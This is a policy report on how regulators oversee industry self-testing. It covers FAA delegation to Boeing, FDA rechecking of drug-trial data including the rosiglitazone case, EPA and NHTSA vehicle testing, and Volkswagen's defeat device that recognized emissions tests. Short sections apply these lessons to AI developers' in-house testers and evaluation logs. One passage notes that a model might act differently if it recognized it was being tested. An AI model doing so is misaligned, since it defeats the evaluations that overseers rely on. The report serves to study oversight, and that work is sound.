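Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. It kept the ODA but tried to fix its weak points. The FAA must now approve each new member of a large airplane maker's unit, which restores much of the control it once had over individual delegates. It may not delegate a compliance finding, or the review of a safety assessment, until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. If that rule had applied in 2016, FAA engineers should have seen the four-second assumption before handing the work to Boeing.

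Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can change an airplane's flight path without a pilot's command. Unit members gained the right to speak directly to FAA staff, and companies that interfere with them face larger penalties. The act also ordered an expert panel to review manufacturers' units and safety cultures.

These changes took years to put into practice. The FAA did not tell companies how to report interference until September 2022, and Boeing did not publish an approved manual with the new procedures until June 2023. Before then, Boeing had taken almost six months on average to notify the FAA of an allegation. Afterwards it did so within seven days, though often without enough detail for the FAA to judge Boeing's investigation.

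The FAA was also slow to resolve allegations. Of 34 that auditors examined in 2024, it had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. Such delays give unit members who report pressure little reason to do so again.

In February 2024, the expert panel reported a gap between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what employees experienced, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. Some of the roughly 1,000 people then in the unit were unsure of their mandate and feared retaliation. This was more than three years after the act, though the panel could not say how much worse things had been before it. DOT OIG also recommended updating the rule on changed products, which had let Boeing present MCAS as a limited addition to an old airplane, and the summary of its 2021 audit still lists that recommendation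 as open.

### Delegated inspections in the factory

Delegation also covers production. Boeing's unit members used to issue the airworthiness certificate for each new airplane after a final inspection. The FAA took the job back for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, after a series of manufacturing defects.

In August 2023, FAA officials asked to return the authority to Boeing, and the official who drafted the request cited steady improvement in the airplanes. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) checked that claim against FAA records of more than 900 final inspections and found that the average number of problems per MAX had risen by almost three between December 2020 and July 2023. This does not prove that the airplanes got worse, because inspectors may have become stricter, but it does not support the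 claim that they improved. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787. When auditors asked for the criteria Boeing had to meet, the FAA could not produce any.

The managers behind the request also did not know that colleagues were investigating allegations of pressure on unit members. But the FAA managers in charge of the inspectors who issued certificates thought pressure was most likely at the final inspection, because Boeing could not deliver an airplane without the certificate.

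Senior officials had not yet approved the request when, on January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the airplane about two months earlier. Before delivery, workers had opened the panel, a plug filling an unused doorway, to repair rivets. A photograph taken after they closed it showed no retaining bolts in three visible places. At the time, the FAA, not Boeing, was issuing the certificates for all new MAX airplanes. But the cabin wall covered the bolt locations, so a government inspector at the end of the line was no more likely than a Boeing inspector to see that bolts were missing.

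The auditors found similar weaknesses earlier in production. The FAA had completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required 54, but serious problems persisted. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors largely chose what to look at and seldom came outside the weekday day shift. They recorded 107 breaches of inspection and testing rules at the 737 factory but classed only three as systemic, so Boeing did not have to find an underlying cause for the other 104.

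Manufacturers are supposed to inspect an early example of each part in full, to confirm that their process can make it correctly. The audit also found that only one of seven 787 fuselage sections had passed such an inspection, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not inspect a section this way until the 534th it built. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed the missing inspections until the auditors asked.

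### The alternating-week test

On September 29, 2025, the FAA resumed letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 airplanes. Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, according to FAA (2025). The agency said this would free inspectors to watch critical assembly stages and look for trends. In May, it had renewed Boeing's ODA for three years.

On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates for both models from the following Monday. Over eight months, the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did (FAA (2026)).

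Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing gave a much better comparison than the one behind the 2023 request. The airplanes came off the same lines, and any improvement or decline at the factory over the winter would have affected both sets of certificates. A large gap between the two sets would have been a clear warning. The result is reasonable evidence that Boeing's inspections did not get drastically worse as soon as the FAA stepped back.

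The quality of those inspections is harder to judge. The FAA's announcement gives no defect counts, no number of airplanes and no definition of "comparable", so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the test could have detected. It also leaves unclear who recorded the findings in Boeing's weeks. If unit members did, similar totals could mean that they were as strict as the FAA, or that they missed more defects on airplanes that had more of them. The FAA could have told these explanations apart by reinspecting a random sample of airplanes that Boeing had already passed, without telling the unit which ones.

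Boeing also knew which weeks its own unit members were doing the inspections, and it had a strong incentive not to pressure them while it was trying to win back the authority. That incentive weakens once the test ends and delivery targets rise. Because the comparison covered only final inspections, it can't show whether the FAA would catch a design flaw like MCAS, which every correctly built airplane would share.

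The best argument for the change is that the FAA promises to move inspectors from signing certificates into the factory. The missing bolts were easiest to see before workers closed the cabin wall, and an inspector signing certificates at the end of the line can't be there. The benefit depends on the FAA keeping that promise and fixing how it chooses what to inspect. In the 2024 audit, DOT OIG recommended specific, measurable criteria for returning the authority, and the FAA agreed. If the FAA published the criteria and the results, others could judge whether Boeing had met them.

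### In-house testers at AI developers

The nearest equivalent to unit members in AI is the staff who test new models for dangerous abilities at developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Like unit members, they know the product well and can examine it more closely than any outsider, but they work for the company whose release they might delay. Unlike unit members, they make no findings for a government. No agency approves their appointment or can remove them, and their employer decides how to act on their results. Since January 2026, California law has protected some of these employees from retaliation when they report serious risks, but it does not require them to tell a regulator what they find. A developer can also keep training a model after its staff have tested an early version, as Boeing kept changing MCAS after its first safety assessment. A government that wanted to rely on these testers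 would at least need to require them to report such changes to someone outside the company. It would also need enough experts of its own to understand the reports, which the FAA's Seattle office often lacked.

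## Letting the company run the trials and rechecking the data: the FDA

The FAA let Boeing's employees decide whether much of the 737 MAX complied with the rules. The FDA lets drug companies run and analyze their own trials, but its own staff recheck the data and decide whether to approve the drug.

Companies run the trials because the 1962 law makes them prove that a drug works, and because few governments would want to run them. Most drugs don't get through human trials, so a public body would spend most of its money on failures. But a company that has invested years in a drug has a strong incentive to make the trial come out well, so the FDA relies on several safeguards, most of which must be in place before the first patient joins.

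### How the rules limit a sponsor's choices

A large trial measures dozens of outcomes. If a useless drug is tested on twenty unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is about 64%. A sponsor that could pick its outcome afterwards would therefore usually have an apparent success to report. To prevent this, the sponsor files a protocol with the FDA in advance, specifying a primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded. A statistical plan sets out how the sponsor will treat dropouts and missing measurements. American law also requires sponsors to list most trials after Phase 1 in a public registry, so outsiders can see if the endpoint changes.

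Besides seeking advice on the endpoint, the sponsor can ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA has 45 days to say whether it accepts the trial design. The FDA can go back on a written agreement only if a substantial scientific problem emerges later.

Randomization stops doctors from giving the new drug to their healthier patients. Blinding hides who is taking which drug, so that hopes or fears about the drug don't affect how patients report symptoms or how doctors record them. In large trials, a monitoring board of outside experts reviews the unblinded results during the trial and can advise the sponsor to stop if patients are being harmed. The sponsor's own staff normally don't see those results, since they might otherwise end the trial when the drug happens to look good.

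### What FDA reviewers do with patient-level data

For trials that began after December 2016, the FDA requires sponsors to submit data in standard formats. One set of files, SDTM, holds what the trial recorded about each patient, such as visits, laboratory values and side effects. A second set, ADaM, holds the variables the sponsor calculated from those records, such as the number of days until a patient's first heart attack. A reviewer can start from a figure in the sponsor's report, find the variable used to produce it and trace that variable back to individual patients' records.

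FDA statisticians first recompute the main result, then repeat the analysis under different assumptions. They might treat every patient who disappeared from the trial as a failure, count events that happened after patients stopped taking the drug, or leave out one hospital's data. If the drug's benefit vanishes under a reasonable alternative assumption, the reviewers have grounds to doubt it.

Physicians at the agency also read individual case records. Sponsors must submit the case report form, the file that a trial site keeps on each participant, for every patient who died or who dropped out because of a side effect. Reviewers can ask for others. The work is slow, and FDA staff have disagreed about how much of it to do. The best-known dispute concerned a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

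### Rosiglitazone and the RECORD trial

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold rosiglitazone as Avandia. The FDA approved it in 1999, and European regulators followed in 2000. They were worried about its effect on the heart and recommended a further trial, which became RECORD. *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) traces what the two agencies did over the next decade.

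RECORD followed 4,447 patients whose diabetes was no longer under control on one older drug. About half added rosiglitazone, and the rest took two older drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea. The trial was open-label, meaning doctors and patients knew who was on which treatment. GSK tried to limit the resulting bias with a committee of specialists who did not know which treatment each patient was on. Doctors at the trial sites reported deaths and hospitalizations, a contractor prepared files that concealed the treatment, and two committee members judged each case.

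The trial was meant to show that rosiglitazone was not much worse than the older drugs, with a limit of 20% on any increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospitalizations. Sloppiness can help the company in this kind of trial. If many patients stop taking their assigned drug, the two groups start to look alike, which makes it harder to show that a drug is better but can make it easier to show that it is not much worse.

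In 2007, before RECORD had finished, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague published a pooled analysis of rosiglitazone trials in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) that found a statistically significant increase in heart attacks. According to Pouwels and van Grootheest, the analysis was possible only because GSK had been required to post its trial results online. GSK published RECORD's final results in 2009. Rosiglitazone had met the trial's 20% limit, but the trial had recorded too few heart attacks to rule out an increase.

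### The reviewer who reread the case files

Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the FDA, read the case report forms of 549 patients rather than relying on the sponsor's tables. He reported problems including missing events, missing information and doubtful decisions by the committee. About four problems worked in rosiglitazone's favor for every one that worked against it, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. The article gives the share of files with a major problem as both one in four and 13%. Medical Xpress (2010) quotes Marciniak as writing that half of the errors were substantial, which might explain the two figures.

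Marciniak blamed the open-label design. The committee did not know who took rosiglitazone, but the people who decided which cases to send it did. He said he would have rejected the design if anyone had consulted him. Nobody at the FDA had reviewed it before the trial started, because the trial came out of the European approval.

Ellis Unger, a more senior FDA official, took the concerns seriously but called the evidence of bias "exploratory" at best. GSK pointed out that it had sent 1,600 events to the committee. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010) reported that the disagreement inside the agency was partly about the reviewer's job. One adviser from the National Institutes of Health told the FDA's expert panel that only completely rejudging the events would make RECORD useful.

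In September 2010 the EMA suspended the drug, and the FDA restricted it. The American rules, described in FDA (2011), allowed only two groups to take rosiglitazone: patients already doing well on it, and patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs and did not want to take its closest rival, pioglitazone. Doctors and patients had to enroll in a special program, and from November 2011 only certified mail-order pharmacies could supply the drug.

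The FDA also told GSK to commission an independent review of RECORD's patient records. An agency official said the aim was to catch events that the original committee might never have received, according to the medical news site MDedge. At the same time the FDA ended TIDE, a double-blind trial comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone. TIDE was a stronger trial than RECORD and the best suited to answer the question, and the expert panel had voted 19 to 11 to continue it. But it had enrolled only about 1,000 of a planned 16,000 patients, and Nissen estimated it would take another eight years.

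### Duke's second reading

GSK paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to do the work, and *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reported the findings. The Duke team wrote a program to search GSK's database for any sign of a death, heart attack or stroke, and staff read the forms to find more. After removing duplicates and false alarms, they had 2,210 suspected events. Two physicians who did not know which treatment the patient had received judged each event, and a larger group settled disagreements.

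The table compares the two sets of judgments, using the same definitions. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, and a figure above 1 means more events on rosiglitazone. The brackets give the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Original committee: rosiglitazone / older drugs | Hazard ratio | Duke: rosiglitazone / older drugs | Hazard ratio |
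|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Death from any cause** | 136 / 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 / 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |
| **Death from a cardiovascular or unknown cause** | 60 / 71 | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 88 / 96 | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| **Heart attack** | 64 / 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 / 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| **Stroke** | 46 / 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 / 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |

The biggest change was in the causes of death. Duke's physicians attributed 184 deaths to cardiovascular or unknown causes, compared with 131 in the original analysis, mostly because they wrote "unknown" where the file held little information. The two groups of experts disagreed about the cause in 52 of the 251 deaths that both had judged. But the reclassified deaths were split almost evenly between the two arms of the trial, so the comparison between the drugs hardly changed.

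These results count against Marciniak's claim that the handling of cases had favored rosiglitazone. If it had, most of the uncounted heart attacks should have been among patients taking the drug. Duke found 11 that the original committee had not counted, five in patients taking rosiglitazone and six in patients taking the older drugs.

The team could do much less about events that the trial sites had never reported. Many research groups had disbanded, and some countries' rules barred access to medical records. Years after the trial, the team added only 328 person-years of follow-up to more than 25,000. Its physicians also felt that about 35% of the events they judged had too little information for a confident decision. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many events went unreported, and that they could not correct other biases from the open-label design.

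### The end of the restrictions

FDA staff mostly accepted Duke's work when a new expert panel met in June 2013. Three senior officials called the mortality data "reassuring". Marciniak disagreed, arguing that Duke was unreliable because it depended on industry money. His managers answered that his memos insulted colleagues and that nobody had assigned them. Another reviewer noted that Marciniak's own rereading in 2010 had not been properly blind, because he had blacked out the treatment information in the files himself. NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) describes the exchange and quotes a reviewer who thought that "no amount of analytical rigor" could make up for RECORD's design.

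Thirteen of the 26 panel members voted to modify the restrictions on rosiglitazone (Avandia), and 12 of them wanted to ease the restrictions. Seven others voted to remove the restrictions, five to keep them and one to withdraw the drug, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013). Nissen had complained that the FDA chose the panel to protect itself. By a rough count in NEJM, 16 members of the 2010 panel did not return, and most of them had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug.

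That November the FDA lifted the restrictions on prescribing and dispensing. It explained that RECORD did not confirm the increase in heart attacks seen in the 2007 analysis, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). This does not show that the drug is safe for the heart, because Duke's figures are consistent with both a 59% increase in heart attacks and a 20% decrease. The decision came too late to affect many patients, because the number of rosiglitazone prescriptions filled by Americans had fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

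Duke's review answered fairly well the charge that GSK's process had mishandled the cases. It could not settle whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks, because the trial's ability to answer that question depended on choices made before it began. Pouwels and van Grootheest draw the same lesson and want regulators to examine safety trial protocols before the trials start. The FDA had by then set numerical limits for new diabetes drugs. The top of the estimated range for relative cardiovascular risk has to stay below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 in studies afterwards. RECORD's combined figure for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke would have met the stricter limit, with a top value of 1.17, but a numerical limit does not help much if the trial is badly designed.

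### What inspectors find at trial sites

FDA reviewers work from what the trial sites reported, so the agency also sends inspectors to the sites. Over several days, the inspectors check whether patients gave consent and whether the investigators followed the protocol. They may also compare the doctor's notes in a patient's hospital record with the data sent to the sponsor. If a site gets the worst of three grades, "official action indicated", the agency typically leaves out its data.

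The FDA inspects few trial sites. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected about 1% of them between 2000 and 2005. In fiscal 2013, one FDA program carried out 644 site inspections and gave about 2% the worst grade. These figures come from *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015).

Seife checked whether doctors reading medical journals would learn what the inspectors had found. He collected documents on 421 inspections that received the worst grade, but the FDA had blacked out so much that he could tie specific violations to only 57 published trials. The FDA had cited researchers for false information in 22 of these trials and for poor records in 35. Three of the 78 articles from the trials mentioned the problems, although for 59 of the articles the inspection had ended at least six months before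 publication. He found no later corrections.

He went looking for the worst inspections, so his sample can't show how common misconduct is, but it does show that the FDA's findings rarely reached the journals. In RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban (unrelated to the rosiglitazone trial RECORD), eight of the 16 inspected sites got the worst grade. The FDA judged the whole study unreliable, but the published article on its results mentions none of this.

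Inspections are most useful when combined with patient-level data. In a large trial of another blood thinner, apixaban, inspectors found that a site in China had apparently altered patient records. Anyone with the full data could repeat the calculation without that site's patients. When they were excluded, the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant, and FDA staff debated whether to let the manufacturer claim that apixaban reduced deaths.

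### Europe's pilot with raw data

European regulators have long worked with less data than the FDA. The EMA's scientific committee bases its assessment mainly on the sponsor's summaries and study reports (EMA, 2022). It can ask for patient-level data but does not receive them by default. Sponsors often send individual records only as PDF listings, which can't easily be analyzed (EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*).

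In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot that was meant to cover about ten applications over two to three years. Companies and assessors both volunteer. EFSPI, the European federation of drug industry statisticians, published the terms. Companies use the same standard formats as in the United States and can generally send a package they prepared for another regulator, which keeps the extra work small. The pilot tests having the analysis done by the national experts leading the review, by the EMA itself, or by the Danish Medicines Agency as a contractor. If the result matters to the assessment, the company sees it and may have to reproduce it.

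The EMA surveyed 60 participants in December 2023, and more than 60% replied. Early benefits included fewer questions to companies and a clearer understanding of applications, according to Pink Sheet's *EU Pilot On Raw Data Analysis Shows Benefits For Streamlining Medicines Evaluation*. The agency has since extended the pilot until further notice. The European Commission has proposed that companies submit patient-level data with every first application.

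This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the volunteers were judging a project they had chosen to join. A better measure would be how often the regulators' calculations differed from the company's, and whether the differences changed any decision.

The rosiglitazone case suggests that access to data does not by itself make a regulator stricter. The FDA and the EMA had similar evidence, but the FDA approved the drug in 1999 as a first treatment for diabetes, while the EMA accepted it only as an addition to other drugs. In 2010 the FDA kept the drug on the market even though its own reviewer had read the case files, while the EMA suspended it. The FDA's commissioner attributed the 2010 difference to the agencies' different legal powers. Pouwels and van Grootheest think the agencies also disagreed about whether any patients were better off with the drug.

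### What rechecking costs and what it misses

A statistician with good data can recompute a result fairly quickly, but rereading cases takes far longer. Duke used 22 physicians, and its results came out more than two and a half years after the FDA asked for the review. No agency could do this for every trial. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* argues that regulators lack the capacity to scrutinize what they already receive and end up trusting the companies' summaries. Its example is another diabetes drug, muraglitazar. An FDA advisory committee recommended approval in 2005, and independent researchers then reanalyzed the trial data and found that the drug was harmful. Publishing the data lets more people check it than a regulator could afford to hire, though sponsors object, citing confidentiality.

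Reviewers are also limited to what the sponsor chose to measure. If a trial does not look for a harm, the files may contain no data on it to recheck. Nissen accused GSK of leaving silent heart attacks, which cause no noticeable symptoms, out of RECORD's results. GSK replied that silent heart attacks had never been an endpoint.

Faked data are harder still to catch, because recomputing a consistent forgery gives the same answer. In one of Seife's cases, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's failing kidneys and liver, so the patient would have looked eligible in the trial's data. The patient died after the first dose of chemotherapy, and the researcher went to prison. Statisticians can search for suspicious patterns, such as values that vary too little, but a forger who knows this can avoid them. Comparing the data with the hospital's own records is a stronger check,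 but the FDA does this at only a small share of sites.

### Logs from tests of AI models

The nearest equivalent to patient-level data for an AI model is a full log of each test: the instructions, everything the model wrote, each action it took and the score. With complete logs, a government tester could recompute a developer's results, apply a stricter scoring rule and check transcripts for scoring errors. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, cites the FDA's independent analysis of company data as a check on industry claims and wants developers to keep much better records. In the United States and Britain, government testers would depend on developers to supply the logs voluntarily.

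Logs would have some of the same gaps as trial data. A developer could run a test ten times and submit the most reassuring run, unless it had filed a plan beforehand. A log also can't show what the model would have done with better instructions, or if it had not recognized that it was being tested. There is often no agreed endpoint either, because makers of general-purpose models rarely make specific claims that anyone could check, as the AI Now Institute points out. But AI testers have one advantage over the FDA, since nobody can rerun the RECORD trial on the same patients. A tester with access to the same version of a model can repeat a sample of the developer's tests to check whether the logs are believable.

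## Running the government's own tests of vehicles and aircraft

Car regulators can buy the same car as any customer and test it themselves, whereas the FDA can recheck a trial's data but can't repeat the trial. Even so, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that met pollution limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road, and government tests did not detect this for years.

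### What the state owns and what it hires

NHTSA has its own laboratory, the Vehicle Research and Test Center in East Liberty, Ohio, but uses it mainly for research. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Research & Testing*, the staff there study crash avoidance, how cars and human bodies behave in a crash, and suspected defects, and their work supports new safety standards. The center is inside a larger proving ground, and in 2016 NHTSA planned to hire that site's operator for support services without competitive bidding.

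Commercial laboratories run the compliance tests. NHTSA's *Compliance Test Laboratories* lists one contractor that tests only brake fluid, one that tests only motorcycle helmets, and another that covers 13 standards, including several for school buses. Contracting out makes sense because dozens of standards need different equipment, some of which NHTSA may need only a few times a year.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates exhaust pollution, does most of its car testing in its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The tests suit a single laboratory because technicians can run every car on the same rollers without destroying it. The laboratory's staff also check its work, and in fiscal 2017 they audited about 30% of all tests, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018).

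The FAA's technical center near Atlantic City is much larger, with more than 5,000 acres, about 250 buildings and a workforce of roughly 4,500 (FAA's *About the Technical Center*). Manufacturers test each new airliner themselves, while the center's engineers study hazards and develop the tests that manufacturers must pass. The engineers have set fires in the body of a DC-10, and their experiments supported the rule requiring fire detection and suppression in all cargo compartments. The fire that destroyed the ValuJet airliner in 1996 had started in a compartment without either. The engineers have also burned bundles of wiring in a mock-up of the space above a cabin ceiling to find out whether the FAA's existing fire test for wiring was strict enough.

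The FAA acquired a retired United Airlines 747SP to study how fuel vapor in a heated tank becomes flammable. New buildings can be fairly cheap compared with aircraft programs. AIN's *FAA Opens New Fire Research Facility in Atlantic City* (2020) puts the cost of the agency's new indoor fire laboratory at $5 million.

In December 1984, the FAA and NASA crashed a remotely piloted Boeing 720 in California to test a fuel additive meant to stop spilled kerosene from turning into a flammable mist. The additive had done well in smaller trials. The airplane came down at the wrong angle and struck steel cutters on the ground, and a large fire broke out. The FAA dropped its plan to require the additive. A single crash can't show how often the additive would have worked, but the smaller trials had not prepared anyone for this result.

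### One NHTSA compliance test

If NHTSA picks a sedan for the year's tests of compliance with its roof-strength standard, it buys one from a dealer, so the manufacturer has no chance to reinforce the roof. For equipment such as helmets or tires, NHTSA takes items at random from factories, distribution centers or shops.

The contract laboratory fixes the car in place and pushes a rigid metal plate down onto one front corner of the roof. For most cars, the roof must withstand three times the car's unloaded weight before the plate has moved five inches. The laboratory follows NHTSA's written procedure and needs the agency's consent to use its own technique. NHTSA can change the procedure without notice, as long as the test still matches the standard.

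If the roof gives way too early, NHTSA investigates and can press the company for a recall. Most of the pressure comes before any formal ruling, because a public hearing over a weak roof would hurt sales more than a quiet repair.

The program covers a small part of the market. Most of NHTSA's annual budget of more than $1 billion goes to states for road safety programs, and each crash test destroys a car. When Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined the program in the 1980s, NHTSA had not selected 10 of its 39 testable standards for testing in at least six fiscal years and had never tested three others. The auditors argued that leaving out the same standards for so long weakened the deterrent, because a company could work out which rules NHTSA was unlikely to check.

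NHTSA covers many more models with its star ratings, which show buyers how well a car protects people in a crash. According to Automotive Fleet, the agency planned to rate 54 models for the 2013 model year and expected its crash ratings, including those carried over from unchanged models, to cover about 85% of vehicles sold. It gets wide coverage from few tests by choosing cars that sell in large numbers. However, a bad rating does not force a recall, and the tests cover only a few kinds of accident.

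### Borrowing NASA's engineers for Toyota

Compliance tests work when a standard defines failure in advance. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota drivers reported that their cars sped up without warning, and many suspected the electronic throttle, which uses sensors and software in place of a cable from the pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars over pedals that stuck or that floor mats could trap. NHTSA had no standard for throttle software and few staff who could evaluate it, so it asked NASA for help, because NASA's engineers had experience looking for rare faults in complex electronics.

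The government expected to spend about $3 million on NASA's study and a wider review by the National Academy of Sciences, including the cost of buying cars whose owners had reported the problem. Toyota let the NASA team read its software, more than 280,000 lines of code. The engineers also exposed cars to strong electromagnetic radiation and took apart sensors, while NHTSA's Ohio center tested cars on its track. In February 2011 NASA reported that it had found no electronic flaw capable of causing the dangerous accelerations that drivers described. The team could open the throttle by simulating two particular electrical faults at once, but it found no sign of this in records of real cars. Data recorders from many of the crashed cars showed that the driver had not braked, which suggested some drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

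NASA cautioned in its report that no reasonable amount of testing could show that such a complex system was free of errors. Two years later, in an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal crash, a software expert who had studied the code for much longer testified that it had serious defects that could cause unintended acceleration. The jury found against Toyota, which then settled. The verdict doesn't refute NASA's conclusion, because the expert had not shown that the fault occurred in the car that crashed, but it shows how hard it is for a regulator to resolve such a question with one study.

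Borrowing NASA's engineers was quick and fairly cheap, and their reputation made the result more credible than one from NHTSA alone. But they took most of the knowledge with them when they left, so NHTSA still needed its own software specialists for the next case. The nuclear regulators, by contrast, have standing arrangements with outside laboratories.

### How the EPA tested cars before 2015

A car needs federal approval for its emissions but not for its safety. The manufacturer applies for a certificate of conformity for each test group, a set of models with similar engines and emission controls. It submits results from its own laboratory, and the EPA retests some cars in Ann Arbor before deciding whether to issue the certificate.

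The car drives on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that imitates the resistance of a road, while instruments measure its exhaust. In the main test, a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,874 seconds, about half an hour. Four other tests cover highway driving, hard acceleration, cold weather and use of the air conditioning. Because every car follows the same pattern, results from different laboratories are comparable. The patterns are also public, so every manufacturer knows how the government will drive its car.

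The EPA retested about 15% of test groups, two-thirds of them chosen at random, according to the undated TransportPolicy page *US: Compliance and Enforcement*. A car that failed got a second test, and the manufacturer could inspect it between the two. The agency's tests of new vehicles generally use cars that belong to the manufacturer, according to EPA's *Private Vehicle Testing*. A company could therefore prepare an unusually clean one.

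The EPA had run into that problem in the 1970s, when it found that some mass-produced cars failed although the prototypes had passed. It began to order unannounced tests of cars taken straight from the assembly line, at the manufacturer's expense. Failing one of these audits could halt sales. Manufacturers soon tested about 100 cars of their own for every one that the EPA audited, and by the mid-1980s failures were rare. The agency moved the staff to other work and eventually stopped auditing cars this way, though it kept the power to do so.

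It relied instead on cars already in use. The EPA still borrows about 150 a year from volunteers in southeast Michigan, usually two or three years after sale. In 2007 it tested 142 cars from 47 test groups, and only one group did badly enough to warrant further investigation. Manufacturers ran about 2,000 such tests that year. These programs could reveal a specially prepared prototype or a part that wore out too soon. But the laboratory drove borrowed cars through the same cycles as new ones, and Volkswagen had written its software to recognize those cycles.

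### How Volkswagen's software recognized the test

Under American law, a car may adjust its emission controls in response to conditions like temperature or speed if the manufacturer discloses this and has an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine. An adjustment that weakens the controls in normal driving without such a reason is a defeat device, which is illegal.

The EPA found that Volkswagen's software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In an emissions test, the car runs on rollers through a known sequence of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a road setting that made the controls less effective, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

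Around 2012, exhaust parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the device was keeping the cars in the test setting on the road. The company improved the software by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, and it installed the new version in cars it had already sold. It did not tell customers or regulators the real purpose of the update.

The Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* dates the deception from about May 2006 to November 2015. Volkswagen used the method in its 2.0-liter diesels and a similar device in its 3.0-liter engines, which it also sold in Audi and Porsche models.

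### Three cars on California roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know what diesel cars emitted outside the laboratory. American emissions limits were stricter than European ones, so it expected cars sold in America to do well and serve as an example for Europe. It hired a team at West Virginia University, and Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California. One car was also driven nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

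Two of the cars were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the measuring equipment was unlikely to be at fault. The team also had both Volkswagens tested in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's pollution regulator, where they met the standard. This difference between the road and laboratory results was the important evidence, though it did not yet prove intent.

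Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults caused the excess emissions, and in December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software change. CARB tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. CARB then kept altering the laboratory tests, and Volkswagen's explanations did not account for the results. In the summer of 2015, CARB and the EPA made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company gave a convincing explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on September 3, and the EPA announced the violation on September 18.

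EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the standard. For the 3.0-liter engines, the maximum was nine times. CARB found the problem in those engines by using "non-traditional" test cycles (CARB, 2015), meaning driving patterns that the software had not been written to recognize.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to roughly $11 billion to compensate owners and reduce pollution. IAV, an engineering company that took part in the conspiracy, agreed to a $35 million fine. Prosecutors chose that amount because a larger fine could have put the firm out of business, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*.

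Outside researchers found the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions, but the company confessed because regulators could refuse to approve its new models. If carmakers certified their own cars for pollution, as they do for safety, Volkswagen could have sold those models while it disputed the findings.

### Why the official tests had missed it

The EPA Office of Inspector General reported the agency's three explanations for missing Volkswagen's software. Diesels were a tiny share of American cars and did not seem to merit special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software. The EPA also relied entirely on the standard test cycles when it retested cars, so it could not catch a device that worked during exactly those cycles. Outside experts told the auditors there had been no clear warning sign and they had expected the threat of American penalties to deter fraud.

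The last of the EPA's reasons is the most convincing. If the agency had retested every diesel it approved, Volkswagen would have passed every time. Buying cars from dealers, as NHTSA does, would not have helped, since the company had put the software in the cars it sold.

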